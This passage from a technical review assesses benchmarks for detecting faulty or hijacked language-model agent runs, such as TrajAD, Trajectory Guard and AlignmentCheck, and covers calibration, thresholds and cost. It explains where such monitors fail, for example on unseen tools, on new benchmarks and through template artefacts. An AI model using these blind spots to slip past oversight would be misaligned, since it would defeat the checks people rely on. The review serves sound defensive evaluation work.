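where I is the task. Each step t contains the model's reasoning rₜ, its action aₜ and the observation oₜ that the tool returns. PolicyGuardBench paired such records with written rules. The benchmarks in this section mostly don't, so a detector has to work out from the task and the steps whether the run went wrong.

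The fault may lie in the order of the steps. For example, an agent that handles a shop's returns normally looks up the order, confirms that the parcel has arrived, issues the refund and e-mails the customer. If it issues the refund before checking for the parcel, the run still contains the same four ordinary steps. A detector that scores each step separately will miss the fault, and so will one that counts how often each tool occurs. Scoring steps separately also misses loops, such as an agent repeating a search that was only useful once, because each search looks ordinary on its own.

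### Planting a fault and training a model to find it

Liu and colleagues define three kinds of anomaly:

- **Task failure:** the agent reasons wrongly or makes a wrong tool call.
- **Process inefficiency:** the agent reaches the goal, but a shorter run would have reached it too.
- **Unwarranted continuation:** the agent carries on although the task is impossible or already finished.

Taken literally, the second definition makes any run with an unnecessary step an anomaly, which probably includes some of their normal runs. In practice, they count only the loops and detours they insert as anomalies.

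The researchers started from 34,436 sound runs in AgentBank, a collection that covers reasoning, mathematics, programming, web navigation and tasks in simulated physical environments. They altered one step of each run and had a language model write the rest so that it followed from the error. The position of the altered step serves as the label, so no annotators are needed. This produced 31,742 anomalous runs, which they paired with the originals. In a sample of 500, human reviewers agreed with the type of anomaly in 96.2% of cases and with its position in 94.5%.

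The team fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on these pairs and called the result TrajAD. The table compares it with four small models prompted without examples. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for anomalous and normal runs.

| | Macro-F1 | Faulty step located |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.307 | 3.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.642 | 9.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.679 | 5.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.704 | 5.5% |
| TrajAD (Qwen3 4B, fine-tuned) | 0.818 | 53.8% |

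Phi-3-Mini scored a macro-F1 of 0.307, lower than the 0.333 that a program would score by always answering "normal". Its precision was 0.68 and its recall 0.28. On a balanced test, those figures are consistent with its macro-F1 only if many replies contained no usable verdict. This version of the model accepts about 4,000 tokens, so some records may have been too long for it.

TrajAD's lead is much larger in locating the fault than in detecting it, but the scoring favours TrajAD. An answer counts only if the step number is exactly right and the model's description of the error resembles the reference text when the two are compared character by character. Only TrajAD was trained on references written in that style. Liu and colleagues added the second condition because models could score about 71.5% on the step number alone, often without identifying the fault. Models may have scored this well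 because Liu and colleagues planted faults preferentially in the middle of runs, which makes the position easier to guess.

A detector trained on planted faults can also learn to recognise signs of the planting instead of the faults. In TrajAD's data, the normal runs are originals from AgentBank, while every anomalous run continues in text from another language model, so TrajAD may have learned to detect the change of writer. When Liu and colleagues left the simulated environments out of training, TrajAD scored 0.831 on them, almost the same as when they were included (0.838). This result doesn't rule out the problem, because the same pipeline produced the anomalies in every domain and a difference in writing style would carry over too. A better control would be to have the language model rewrite the second half of normal runs without introducing a fault.

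They conclude that specialised training is necessary. Their results support this only for models of up to eight billion parameters, since they tested no larger ones.

### Isolation forests, model judges and a small network

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) includes the classical detectors that Liu and colleagues left out. The normal runs are lists of commands or tool calls from two public datasets. In each anomalous run, GPT-5 planted one to three steps that looked plausible but did not belong, such as closing the music app halfway through a search for new releases.

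The classical detectors received the average of the embeddings of a run's steps, and averaging hides the fault. In a run of ten steps, one odd step moves the average by only a tenth of its distance from the others, and changing the order of the steps doesn't change the average.

Advani's own detector, also called Trajectory Guard, is a small recurrent network that reads the step embeddings in order and compresses them into 128 numbers. It trains on normal runs with the loss

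L = L_contrastive + 0.5 · L_reconstruction.

The contrastive term pulls each task towards its own run and away from the runs of other tasks. The reconstruction term trains the network to rebuild the sequence of steps from the 128 numbers, which should be harder if the sequence is unusual. On validation data, F1 was 0.82 with the contrastive term alone, 0.75 with the reconstruction term alone and 0.92 with both.

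| | F1, planted faults | Time per run |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 0.53 | under 1 ms |
| One-class SVM | 0.55 | not given |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.69 | not given |
| Phi-3-mini, prompted | 0.81 | 892 ms |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, prompted | 0.85 | 557 ms |
| GPT-4o mini, prompted | 0.92 | 735 ms |
| Trajectory Guard | 0.92 | 32 ms |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, prompted | 0.95 | 603 ms |

Trajectory Guard scored 0.88 on one dataset and 0.94 on the other. It came close to the best prompted model in about a twentieth of the time, although the times for the three commercial models include a call to a provider's server.

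About 46% of the test runs are anomalous, so flagging every run would give an F1 of 0.63. Isolation forest and the one-class SVM both scored lower. Isolation forest's precision was 0.43, so its alerts were slightly less accurate than random picks. The result is fair for averaged embeddings, but it doesn't extend to classical detectors in general because Advani gave these detectors no information about order or length.

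Planting a fault adds steps to a run. In the two examples Advani prints, the anomalous runs are two steps longer than the normal ones. The network's reconstruction error rises on long runs, including valid ones, so the network may partly be detecting length. Advani did not test a rule that only counts steps.

Two other test sets contain failures that GPT-5 did not plant. Trajectory Guard flagged 86% of the 3,802 runs from the security benchmark RAS-Eval and 92% of the 184 runs from Who&When, a collection of failed runs by groups of agents. Neither set contains normal runs, so a program that flags everything would score 100% on both, and the detector's false alarm rate on these systems is unknown.

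### Checking whether planting left a trace

*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts planted faults as evidence only if they meet certain conditions. One is that a program looking only for side effects of the planting should not find the faults easily.

Their own first attempt failed this condition. They had redirected links between steps to make a step appear to use an outdated version of a file. This broke a pattern that holds in every clean record, and a program that checked only for that pattern found every fault. In a second attempt, they changed a value in a tool call and rebuilt the links from the edited record, which kept the pattern intact. However, it was still undecided whether the second set met three of the five conditions, and human reviewers had not yet confirmed that the faults were real. They therefore publish both sets only as diagnostics.

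Zhao and colleagues found a similar leak in a task that involves no runs. Detectors had to find tools that an agent's configuration grants unnecessarily. In one of the six sources, the required tool is always listed first, so a rule based only on position found all 510 unnecessary tools with no false alarms.

Detectors did less well on real runs with known outcomes than on planted faults. AUROC for telling failed runs from successful ones ranged from 0.319 to 0.850 on 376 programming runs and from 0.490 to 0.665 on 660 customer-service runs. On 126 failed runs from Who&When, the best method picked the step that caused the failure 45% of the time, compared with 12% for random guessing. These results suggest that scores above 0.9 on planted faults are a poor guide to performance on natural ones, but they don't measure how much planting inflates scores, because detecting a failed task is a different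 problem from detecting a planted fault.

### Faults that occur on their own

*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) records mistakes that agents make on their own. Groups of agents solve escape-room puzzles built from small problems with known answers, so a program can label every wrong step. The dataset contains 5,200 runs by five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8.

Depending on the model, between 7.7% and 30.4% of the failed actions occurred in puzzles that the agents solved anyway, so checking only the final answer would miss them. Ma and colleagues tested 25 detectors and report that these depend heavily on labelled examples. The gap between detectors with and without labels was about 1.5 times as large as on the tables in ADBench. Errors that set off later errors were among the hardest to detect.

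A wrong answer counts as an anomaly here even when it is common. GPT-4.1 got the last reasoning step of a puzzle wrong 58.5% of the time, so a detector that relies on rarity would tend to flag the correct answers for that step. This may partly explain the advantage of labelled examples.

Most agent work has no answer key. *OpenClawBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) draws on 31,264 runs of the OpenClaw agent, powered by six open models, on a public set of tool-use tasks. Three of its researchers also worked on TrajAD. In this benchmark, an anomaly is a fault in how the agent worked, even if it completed the task. Examples include writing to a file before resolving an ambiguity and making a firm claim on weak evidence.

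They report that 9.3% of the successful runs contain such a fault, and present this as a gap between outcome and process. But 99.6% of all runs passed the task's own check, so 9.3% is essentially the anomaly rate of the whole dataset and is weak evidence about whether success is a useful sign of sound work.

The main comparison covers 2,646 runs, of which 14.8% carry an anomaly label.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Runs flagged |
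|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, prompted | 0.241 | 0.813 | 0.372 | 49.8% |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 0.289 | 0.813 | 0.426 | 41.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B, fine-tuned | 0.660 | 0.813 | 0.729 | 18.2% |

All three find the same share of the labelled anomalies. The fine-tuned model performs best because it raises far fewer false alarms, meaning alerts that disagree with the label.

### Who decided what was anomalous

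Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wrote those labels. It also labelled the runs on which Gemma was fine-tuned, so Gemma had thousands of examples of what DeepSeek labels as an anomaly. GPT-5.4 had only a short instruction, without the guide that defines the five types of anomaly. Liu and colleagues also kept only the labels that DeepSeek marked as high-confidence, and they compared training checkpoints partly by their F1 on the test runs. Each of these choices could raise Gemma's score, and the researchers acknowledge that the headline figure may be optimistic.

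They also had two people label 300 of the test runs without seeing DeepSeek's labels. The people settled on 25 anomalies. DeepSeek had flagged all 25, plus another 20 runs that the people considered normal. The paper describes this as 93.3% agreement, but a program that always answered "normal" would agree with the people on 91.7% of the runs. DeepSeek's F1 against the human labels is 0.71.

| F1 against human labels, 300 runs | Short instruction | With the guide |
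|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.286 | 0.557 |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.345 | 0.597 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.303 | 0.704 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.448 | 0.750 |
| Gemma 3 12B, fine-tuned | 0.583 | 0.600 |

(The two scores for the fine-tuned model come from different inference software. Under the same software, they are 0.557 and 0.600.)

With the guide in the prompt, GPT-5.4 nearly matches the fine-tuned model's score of 0.583, and MiniMax-M3 and Gemma 4 31B exceed it. The fine-tuned model's lead of 0.30 in the main comparison therefore depends largely on which models had been given the definition. However, the guide also gives the prompted models some advantage, because it contains the rules that settled most of the disagreements between the two people. The scores are also imprecise because there are only 25 anomalies. The 95% interval is 0.44 to 0.71 for the fine-tuned model and 0.60 to 0.86 for Gemma 4 31B.

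Leaving one of the six agent models out of the training data lowered F1 on that model's runs only slightly, from 0.793 to 0.767. But DeepSeek had labelled those runs too, so the test shows that Gemma can apply DeepSeek's standard to a new agent, not that the standard is right.

### Rare cases in an audit of eleven evaluations

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examines how eleven papers, including *TrajAD* and *Trajectory Guard*, evaluate their detectors. Attacks or anomalies make up 16% to 86% of the test sets that contain both classes. None of the papers varies that share, and six do not test on data from a second benchmark or source.

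Abbasi and colleagues ran experiments on hijacked agents to find out what such evaluations miss. A hijacked agent is one that has begun to follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's. They tested a released prompt, a reimplementation of one published design, and simple detectors of their own. The results therefore show what can go wrong, but they don't show that the eleven published detectors fail.

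One detector is a logistic regression on how often each tool appears in a run and on general features such as run length. Its AUROC is 0.879 on AgentDrift, a benchmark of synthetic runs. At a threshold fixed on the training data, it catches 77% of the hijacked runs and flags 19% of the others. About half of the test runs are hijacked, so its precision is 0.80. If only 2% were hijacked, the same error rates would give a precision of 0.076, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. A recurrent network that takes the tools in order as input has a higher AUROC, 0.936, but its precision would be only 0.238 if 2% of runs were hijacked.

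A detector's measured precision also depends on which harmless runs the benchmark includes. Some of those in AgentDrift are "hard negatives", harmless runs that resemble hijacked ones. The regression flags 39% of these but only 12% of the ordinary harmless runs. If 2% of runs are hijacked, its precision is 0.117 when all the harmless runs are ordinary and 0.039, a third as high, when all are hard negatives.

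### Tools that were missing from training

Test runs usually involve the same tools as the training runs, but companies add new tools all the time. Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of a growing share of the tools at test time and left everything else unchanged.

| AUROC on AgentDrift | All tools known | About half known | None known |
|---|---|---|---|
| General features only | 0.830 | 0.830 | 0.830 |
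| General features and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.825 | 0.787 |
| Recurrent network | 0.936 | not given | 0.674 |

The network is the best of the three when every tool appeared in its training runs and the worst when none did, and its false-alarm rate rises from 4.5% to 73.7%. This happens because the network represents every unknown tool by one special token. No training run contains an unknown tool, so training never adjusts the token's representation.

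Replacing a fifth of the tool names with the unknown token during training largely solves the problem. The network's AUROC with no known tools rises to 0.794, and its score with all tools known does not fall. An ordinary benchmark would not show that this step is needed, because a detector can do well on a test set with familiar tools by memorising them.

### From one benchmark to another

In the transfer test, detectors trained on AgentDrift scored recorded runs from AgentDojo, another benchmark of hijacked agents. Only 7 of AgentDojo's 67 tools occur in AgentDrift. The comparison also includes AlignmentCheck, a published prompt for judging with a language model whether each action serves the user's request. It needs no training on either benchmark. The table gives AUROC.

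| | AgentDrift | AgentDojo, without training there | AgentDojo, after training there |
|---|---|---|---|
| General features only | 0.830 | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| General features and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Recurrent network | 0.936 | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Step embeddings | 0.998 | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Word frequencies | 0.999 | 0.520 | 0.996 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 0.930 | – |
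| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 0.934 | – |

None of the trained detectors does better than chance on the new benchmark, AgentDojo. The same designs do well after training on it (last column), so AgentDojo is not too hard for them.

The word-frequency detector helps to explain the failure. It is nearly perfect when trained and tested on the same benchmark, because in each benchmark certain words distinguish the classes. In AgentDrift's training set, the token "2026" appears in 74% of the ordinary harmless runs, 5% of the hijacked runs and none of the hard negatives. This is an accident of the templates that generated the data. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed phrases appears in 99.6% of the hijacked runs and none of the harmless ones, and searching for those phrases alone gives an AUROC of 0.998. Such words separate the classes without showing how a hijacked agent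 behaves, and they are useless on another dataset.

AlignmentCheck performs slightly worse on AgentDrift than the logistic regression with tool counts. Testing on AgentDrift alone would therefore favor the regression, which fails completely on AgentDojo. AlignmentCheck's AgentDojo result may be somewhat inflated, because Meta, which released the prompt, had evaluated it on that benchmark. Abbasi and colleagues tested only one pair of benchmarks, in one direction, and the two differ in too many ways to isolate why the regression failed.

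A detector that ranks runs well can still raise too many false alarms to be useful. With Llama, AlignmentCheck's own yes-or-no decisions flag 90% of the hijacked runs in AgentDojo but also 17% of the harmless ones. If 2% of runs are hijacked, that implies a precision of 0.096. Claude flags only 4% of the harmless AgentDojo runs, for a precision of 0.32 at the same hijacking rate. On AgentDrift, however, Claude flags 31% of the runs that were not hijacked, and its precision falls to 0.054.

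## Thresholds, repeatability, memorised test data and cost

AlignmentCheck's false alarms showed that a good ranking is not enough. A user also has to choose a cutoff, get the same result on repeated runs, know that the model had not memorised the benchmark, and pay for every item.

### Scores that bunch at a few values

A model asked for a number from 0 to 100 usually gives one of a few round numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models questions on general knowledge, arithmetic and common misconceptions, and had them rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common ratings made up 78.2% to 92.1% of its total, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 on 68.4% of the questions, but only 79% of those answers were right.

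A model writes an anomaly score in the same way as it writes its confidence in an answer, so anomaly scores probably bunch together too. AUROC hides much of this problem because it counts a tie as half a success. In the same test, stated confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.88. But if a user wants a short list and two thirds of the items score 100, no cutoff will flag only the top tenth.

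A coarser confidence scale helps a little. Every model's stated confidence was more informative, relative to the model's accuracy, on a scale of 0 to 20 than on a scale of 0 to 100. For GPT-5.2, this measure of efficiency rose from 0.92 to 0.95.

Comparing items directly avoids many ties. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, used a model to pick the best of several chatbot replies. When the model scored each reply separately, 67% of pairs tied. In a test with two replies per prompt, having the model compare them directly increased the share of the possible improvement it achieved from 21.1% to 61.2%. Ranking a million items this way would take roughly 20 million comparisons, so the method suits only short lists.

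Another remedy is to use token probabilities instead of a sampled yes-or-no verdict. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes the sampled verdict as a one-bit version of the distribution behind it, which creates many ties and loses most of the ranking information. The probability of "yes" keeps that information. Computing it requires adding up the probabilities of all the tokens that express each verdict, such as "Yes" and "YES" for yes, but some commercial services reveal only the 20 most likely tokens.

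### A high AUROC without a usable threshold

Suppose a model scores 10,000 items, of which 100 are anomalies, and uses only three values.

| Score | Anomalies | Normal items |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80 | 396 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 1,485 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 8,019 |

The user has only two cutoffs that separate any items, even though the AUROC is 0.94, which most papers would present as a strong result. Flagging the items that score 0.9 gives 476 alerts, of which 17% are correct. Also flagging those that score 0.5 gives 1,976 alerts, of which 5% are correct. A team that can check 100 items a day has no cutoff that produces 100 alerts, and a random 100 of the 476 would contain about 17 anomalies.

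The precision available at a cutoff depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the share of anomalies flagged divided by the share of normal items flagged:

precision / (1 − precision) = likelihood ratio × π / (1 − π),

where π is the base rate. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violent re-arrests, uses this relation to show that half of the flags can be correct at a base rate of 1% only if the ratio is at least 99. In the example, the stricter cutoff catches 80% of the anomalies and 4% of the normal items, for a ratio of 20. No choice between the two cutoffs can make up the difference.

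### Stated probabilities and the base rate

Setting a cutoff would be easy if the scores were calibrated, meaning that 90% of the items that score 0.9 really are anomalies, and so on for every other value. Models differ greatly in this respect, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *ConfidenceBench*. They gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each, and measured the Brier score,

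B = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the stated probability that answer i is right, and yᵢ is 1 if it is right and 0 if not. Lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% would score 0.1875.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103 (lower is better), about the same as a human volunteer's 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time. The Brier score reflects accuracy as well as calibration, but a score above 0.25 is hard to explain without severe overconfidence.

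Good calibration on quiz questions does not carry over to rare anomalies. Suppose a model gives an item a 0.9 probability of being anomalous, and this would be correct if half of all items were anomalous. The odds are then 9 to 1. If only 1% of items are anomalous and the model scores them the same way, the odds fall to 9 × (1/99), or about 0.09, and the correct probability is about 8%. A user with labelled items can correct the scores, or tell the model the base rate and check whether it uses it. A user without labels can only choose how many items to flag, which works badly if the scores are tied.

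### Flagging too much

*TSQueryBench* (Sivalingam, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) asked six models to count and locate the anomalies in 100 synthetic series, each containing one to ten. A position counted as correct if it was within two steps of a true anomaly.

| | Correct count | F1 for positions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 25% | 0.87 |
| Qwen3 8B | 12% | 0.53 |
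| Claude 3 Haiku | 1% | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1% | 0.34 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0% | 0.28 |

Sivalingam and colleagues conclude that models tend to report too many anomalies. They do not give the share of series in which this happened, and they show only one example, in which Qwen3 found all nine anomalies and reported two false ones. Every series contained at least one anomaly, and in that example they asked Qwen3 how many there were, so the test does not show how often a model would report an anomaly in a series without any.

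Some of the extra anomalies may be duplicates. On the shortest series, Gemma 4 had an F1 of 0.991 but counted the anomalies correctly only 56% of the time. If each true anomaly could match only one reported position, that many wrong counts would keep F1 below 0.98, even with ten anomalies in every series. The scoring therefore probably accepts two positions for one anomaly. A model that lists both the jump and the return to normal would count that anomaly twice.

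The evidence from other tasks is clearer. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests models that check bibliographies for fabricated citations. If 2% of the entries are fabricated, only 4.0% of GPT-5.1's flags are correct. By the formula above, its likelihood ratio is about 2, so it is only about twice as likely to flag a fabricated citation as a genuine one. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 catch at least 89% of the fabrications, but their precision is below 3%, which implies they flag more than half of the genuine citations.

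Over-flagging also distorts statistics. A platform might have a model label a sample of posts to estimate how many break a rule. The measured share is

m = rθ + f(1 − θ),

where θ is the true share, r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate. If one post in 1,000 breaks the rule, r is 90% and f is 1%, the measured share is 1.09%, about eleven times the truth. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends estimating f on a recent checked sample and solving for θ:

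θ = (m − f) / (r − f).

When violations are rare, a small error in f can badly distort the corrected share. Estimating f at 0.9% instead of the true 1% gives a corrected share of 0.21%, twice the true value. The paper adds that experts usually find the false positives to be close to the policy's limit, and that few are harmless posts.

Not all models over-flag. In the security-log test by Henshaw and Karmakar, Qwen 2.5 7B raised one false alarm on 24 normal scenarios but missed 16 of the 51 anomalies. A test of a new model therefore needs to measure both false alarms and missed anomalies, with enough normal items to estimate the false-alarm rate. If a detector raises no false alarms on 24 normal items, its true false-alarm rate could still be above 10%.

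### The same item with a different score

An isolation forest with a fixed seed gives a row the same score every time. A language model's score can change with details unrelated to the item, such as the grading scale. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini grade the same answers on 13 numerical scales and converted all the grades to a range of 0 to 100. Of these grades, 14.2% differed by more than 10 points from those given on a scale of 0 to 5, and 5.7% differed by more than 20. On the scale of 0 to 1, which *AD-LLM* and *ReTabAD* use, 15.6% differed by more than 10 points. The share was higher on unusual scales, averaging 81.5% on a scale of 6.2 to 7.2.

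Part of this variation may come from rerunning the model rather than from changing the scale. The paper uses the scale of 0.74 to 1.48 in two experiments, both with GPT-5-mini as the judge. On one benchmark, 28.8% of the grades moved by more than 10 points in the first experiment and 13.8% in the second. A control that repeated the 0-to-5 scale would show how much of the 14.2% is due to the change of scale.

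Henshaw and Karmakar ran GPT-OSS 20B three times on their 75 scenarios without changing anything between runs. It returned 22, 29 and 29 usable replies, and its accuracy on those was 95.5%, 89.7% and 86.2%. These accuracies correspond to 21, 26 and 25 correct answers, so the run with the highest reported accuracy classified the fewest scenarios correctly.

Prompt wording and the order of items also affect results. In *AD-LLM*, a small change of wording tripled the number of texts on which Llama 3.1 failed. Kim and colleagues list the order of candidate answers among the known influences on models that grade text. In batch anomaly detection, shuffling the rows, rerunning the prompt and counting how many flags change tests the effect of order directly. Averaging over several orders reduces the effect, as it does for column orders in AnoLLM, but each extra order requires another run.

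Changing the model can invalidate a threshold. In Dai and Wang's test, the most common value was 90 for the two Llama 4 models, 95 for GPT-5.2 and 100 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If anomaly scores behave similarly, a cutoff of 92 would exclude the most common score from a Llama 4 model but include the most common score from GPT-5.2. Newer models aren't reliably better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a worse Brier score than Google's 2.5-generation models.

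A company can guard against this by keeping a fixed set of labelled items and retesting the detector on it after every change of model or prompt. The set has to be fairly large. With 100 anomalies and a recall of 90%, the standard error is three percentage points, so a drop to 85% could easily be chance.

### Test data that the model may have memorised

IMDB film reviews, the HDFS logs and most tables in ADBench were public for years before current models were trained. A model that has memorised a table may recall the answer instead of detecting anomalies. Some public files include the label. For example, if a census file lists each person's income bracket in the last column, a model that has memorised the file can identify the high earners by completing the row from memory.

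Row completion is the most direct test for memorisation. The tester gives the model several consecutive rows from the original file and asks for the next one. The model shows memorisation if it reproduces details that the earlier rows do not determine, since it could produce a merely plausible row by imitating the pattern. A guess would match six unpredictable digits only once in a million attempts. In a variant of the test, the tester hides one value in a row and asks the model to fill it in. Failing these tests is weak evidence that the data are new to the model, because it may remember which values go with which labels without being able to recite a row.

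In *Elephants Never Forget* (2024), Bordt, Nori and colleagues applied such tests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found that the models had memorised many popular tables word for word. The models predicted better on familiar tables than on tables released after their training, so memorisation inflated their scores. They still did reasonably well on the new tables, which the researchers attribute largely to general knowledge. The prediction tasks were classification tasks, and both models are now old, so the results don't show how much memorisation inflates a current model's results in anomaly detection.

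Another common test for memorisation is to disguise the column names. Changing "resting pulse" to "column C" gives the model fewer cues for recalling the original file. But the model also can't use its knowledge that 140 is high for a resting pulse, and such knowledge is the main reason for using a language model on a table. A lower score after the change could mean that the model had memorised the table, that it was using the meaning of the columns, or both. *ReTabAD*'s gain from column descriptions is ambiguous for the same reason.

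A better way to tell the two explanations apart is to change the data without changing its meaning. The tester can rename "resting pulse" to "heart rate at rest", reorder the columns, or change each value slightly, so that 71 becomes 72. The rows then no longer match the file, but a pulse of 140 is still unusual. If the score then falls sharply, memorisation is the more likely explanation for the original score. Changes to the values must be small, because a large one can turn a normal row into an anomaly.

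Data newer than the model give the cleanest test. Henshaw and Karmakar generated new logs on a testbed instead of using the public datasets, while ffrench-Constant and colleagues keep their questions private. But new data lose this advantage once a later model trains on them, and outsiders can't check private data for mistakes like those researchers have found in public benchmarks. New records can also contain familiar patterns. For example, repeated failed logins followed by a success are a standard sign of an attack, and a model's training data will include many descriptions of this pattern.

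### A million items a day

The price of prompting grows with the number of items. Suppose each item needs 500 tokens of input and a reply of 50 tokens, and a provider charges five times as much for output as for input. At p dollars per million input tokens, a million items cost

500p + 50 × 5p = 750p dollars.

Prices change often and differ greatly between models, so the table uses round figures for illustration instead of a particular provider's rates.

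| Price per million input tokens | Daily cost, short reply | Daily cost with 1,000 tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $75 | $575 |
| $1 | $750 | $5,750 |
| $5 | $3,750 | $28,750 |

Reasoning multiplies the cost by almost eight here. Putting several items in one prompt lowers the cost because the items share the instructions. If 400 of the 500 input tokens in a single-item prompt are instructions, a prompt with 15 items uses about 127 input tokens per item. However, each item's score may then depend on the other items in the prompt.

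Delay matters as much as price. In Henshaw and Karmakar's test, the average time per item was 0.83 seconds for Qwen 2.5 7B, 1.86 for Llama 3.1 8B and 4.94 for GPT-OSS 20B. At that speed, Qwen would take 9.6 days to process a million items one after another. A company with a million items a day would need ten copies of Qwen running at once to keep up, or 58 copies of GPT-OSS. An isolation forest that takes a millisecond per item can process a million in 17 minutes on one machine.

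Paying people to read the alerts can cost more than either. A false-alarm rate of 1% produces about 10,000 false alerts a day. At one minute each, reading them takes 167 hours, a full day's work for 21 people. A more expensive model with fewer false alarms could therefore cost less overall.

*On Cost-Effectiveness of Language Models for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Yassine, Cagliero and Vassio, 2026) measured both accuracy and running time on the Yahoo signals. Chronos forecasts the signal, and the program flags large forecast errors. The F1 scores for AER and ARIMA are averages of the paper's four results for the Yahoo subsets.

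| | F1 on Yahoo | Seconds per series |
|---|---|---|
| AER | 0.847 | not given |
| ARIMA | 0.767 | not given |
| Chronos T5, fine-tuned | 0.730 | 120 |
| GPT-4 with examples and reasoning | 0.724 | 14 |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned to forecast | 0.692 | 34 |
| SigLLM forecasting with Mistral 7B | 0.534 | 280 |
| GPT-4o-mini, plot | 0.513 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, plot | 0.317 | 1.9 |

Yassine and colleagues conclude that models with fewer than a billion parameters are cost-effective, because they match much larger ones. But their cost comparison omits ARIMA, which beats every language model on these signals. The scores for Chronos and the fine-tuned GPT-2 are too high, because for each subset the researchers chose whichever rule for flagging errors scored best. The billed costs are hard to use because some may be per series and others for the whole dataset. They range from $0.001 for Gemini to $2.146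 for GPT-4o-mini, although both models received plots. All the commercial models date from 2024 or earlier.

### Filtering first and reviewing afterwards

A detector that needs little compute can score every item and pass only the most suspicious ones to a language model. *ReForest* (Seo, Bang and colleagues, 2026) does this in four steps, with an isolation forest as the detector.

1. The forest scores every row and passes on a fixed share of them, starting with the highest scores. The share is 1.5 times the proportion of anomalies in the labelled training data, within limits of 5% and 50%.
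2. For each of these rows, a program takes the four trees that isolated it in the fewest splits and writes out the splits in words, with notes on how extreme the values are.
3. A language model reads this description and gives a score from 0 to 10.
4. The final score is α × P + (1 − α) × S/10, where P is the forest's score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and S is the model's score.

The weight α is 0.75 when P is close to 0 or 1 and 0.25 when P is close to 0.5, so the language model has the most influence on borderline cases. About 15–20% of the rows reach the model.

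| | Hepatitis: precision | Hepatitis: recall | Hepatitis: F1 | Loans: precision | Loans: recall | Loans: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| ReForest | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.34 |

Seo and colleagues claim in their abstract that ReForest improves recall by an average of 21%, but on the hepatitis data recall fell from 0.69 to 0.60. The gain in F1 on that data is much smaller than the standard deviation of 0.08 across runs. The result on loan defaults is more convincing, but on home loans an autoencoder did better than ReForest. Seo and colleagues do not name the language model they used. ReForest is not an unsupervised detector, because they need labels to set the share of rows to pass on.

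The language model's explanations also need checking. In one example, the forest flagged a 73-year-old with heart disease, high blood pressure and very high blood sugar. The language model correctly called the patient normal (no stroke) because the risk factors were "likely managed", but nothing in the printed record supports that assumption.

The review step can't recover an anomaly that the filter has dropped. If the filter passes on a share r₁ of the anomalies and the language model recognises a share r₂ of those, the system's recall is r₁ × r₂. The table below assumes a million items with 1,000 anomalies, a filter that passes on 2% of the items and 80% of the anomalies, and a language model that flags 90% of the anomalies and 5% of the normal items it reads.

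| | Model reads everything | Model reads the filtered 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Items read | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Anomalies found | 900 | 720 |
| False alarms | 49,950 | 960 |
| Precision | 1.8% | 43% |
| Daily cost at $1 per million input tokens | $750 | $15 |

The filter misses 180 anomalies that the model would have caught, but it cuts cost and false alarms by 98%. That might be worthwhile for card payments, but probably isn't for aircraft faults. The precision in the second column is optimistic, because the model may be more likely to flag the normal items that the filter also flags. If the model flagged 15% of those normal items instead of 5%, precision would be 20%.

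More seriously, a filter that looks for rare values drops semantic anomalies and common policy violations, the cases where a language model has most to add. If ECOD had filtered the eight adults in the earlier example, it would have dropped the person of 187 cm and 52 kg first. A rare-value filter would also drop most of the chatbot's 300 forbidden delivery promises. Seo and colleagues do not report how many anomalies their forest drops, so it is unclear whether the filter or the later scoring caused ReForest's missed cases.

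A user can estimate how many anomalies the filter rejects by also sending the model a random sample of the rejected items. In the example, the filter rejects 980,000 items, of which 200 are anomalies. A random sample of 10,000 would contain about two anomalies, so the estimate would be rough unless the sample were much larger or the check ran for many days.

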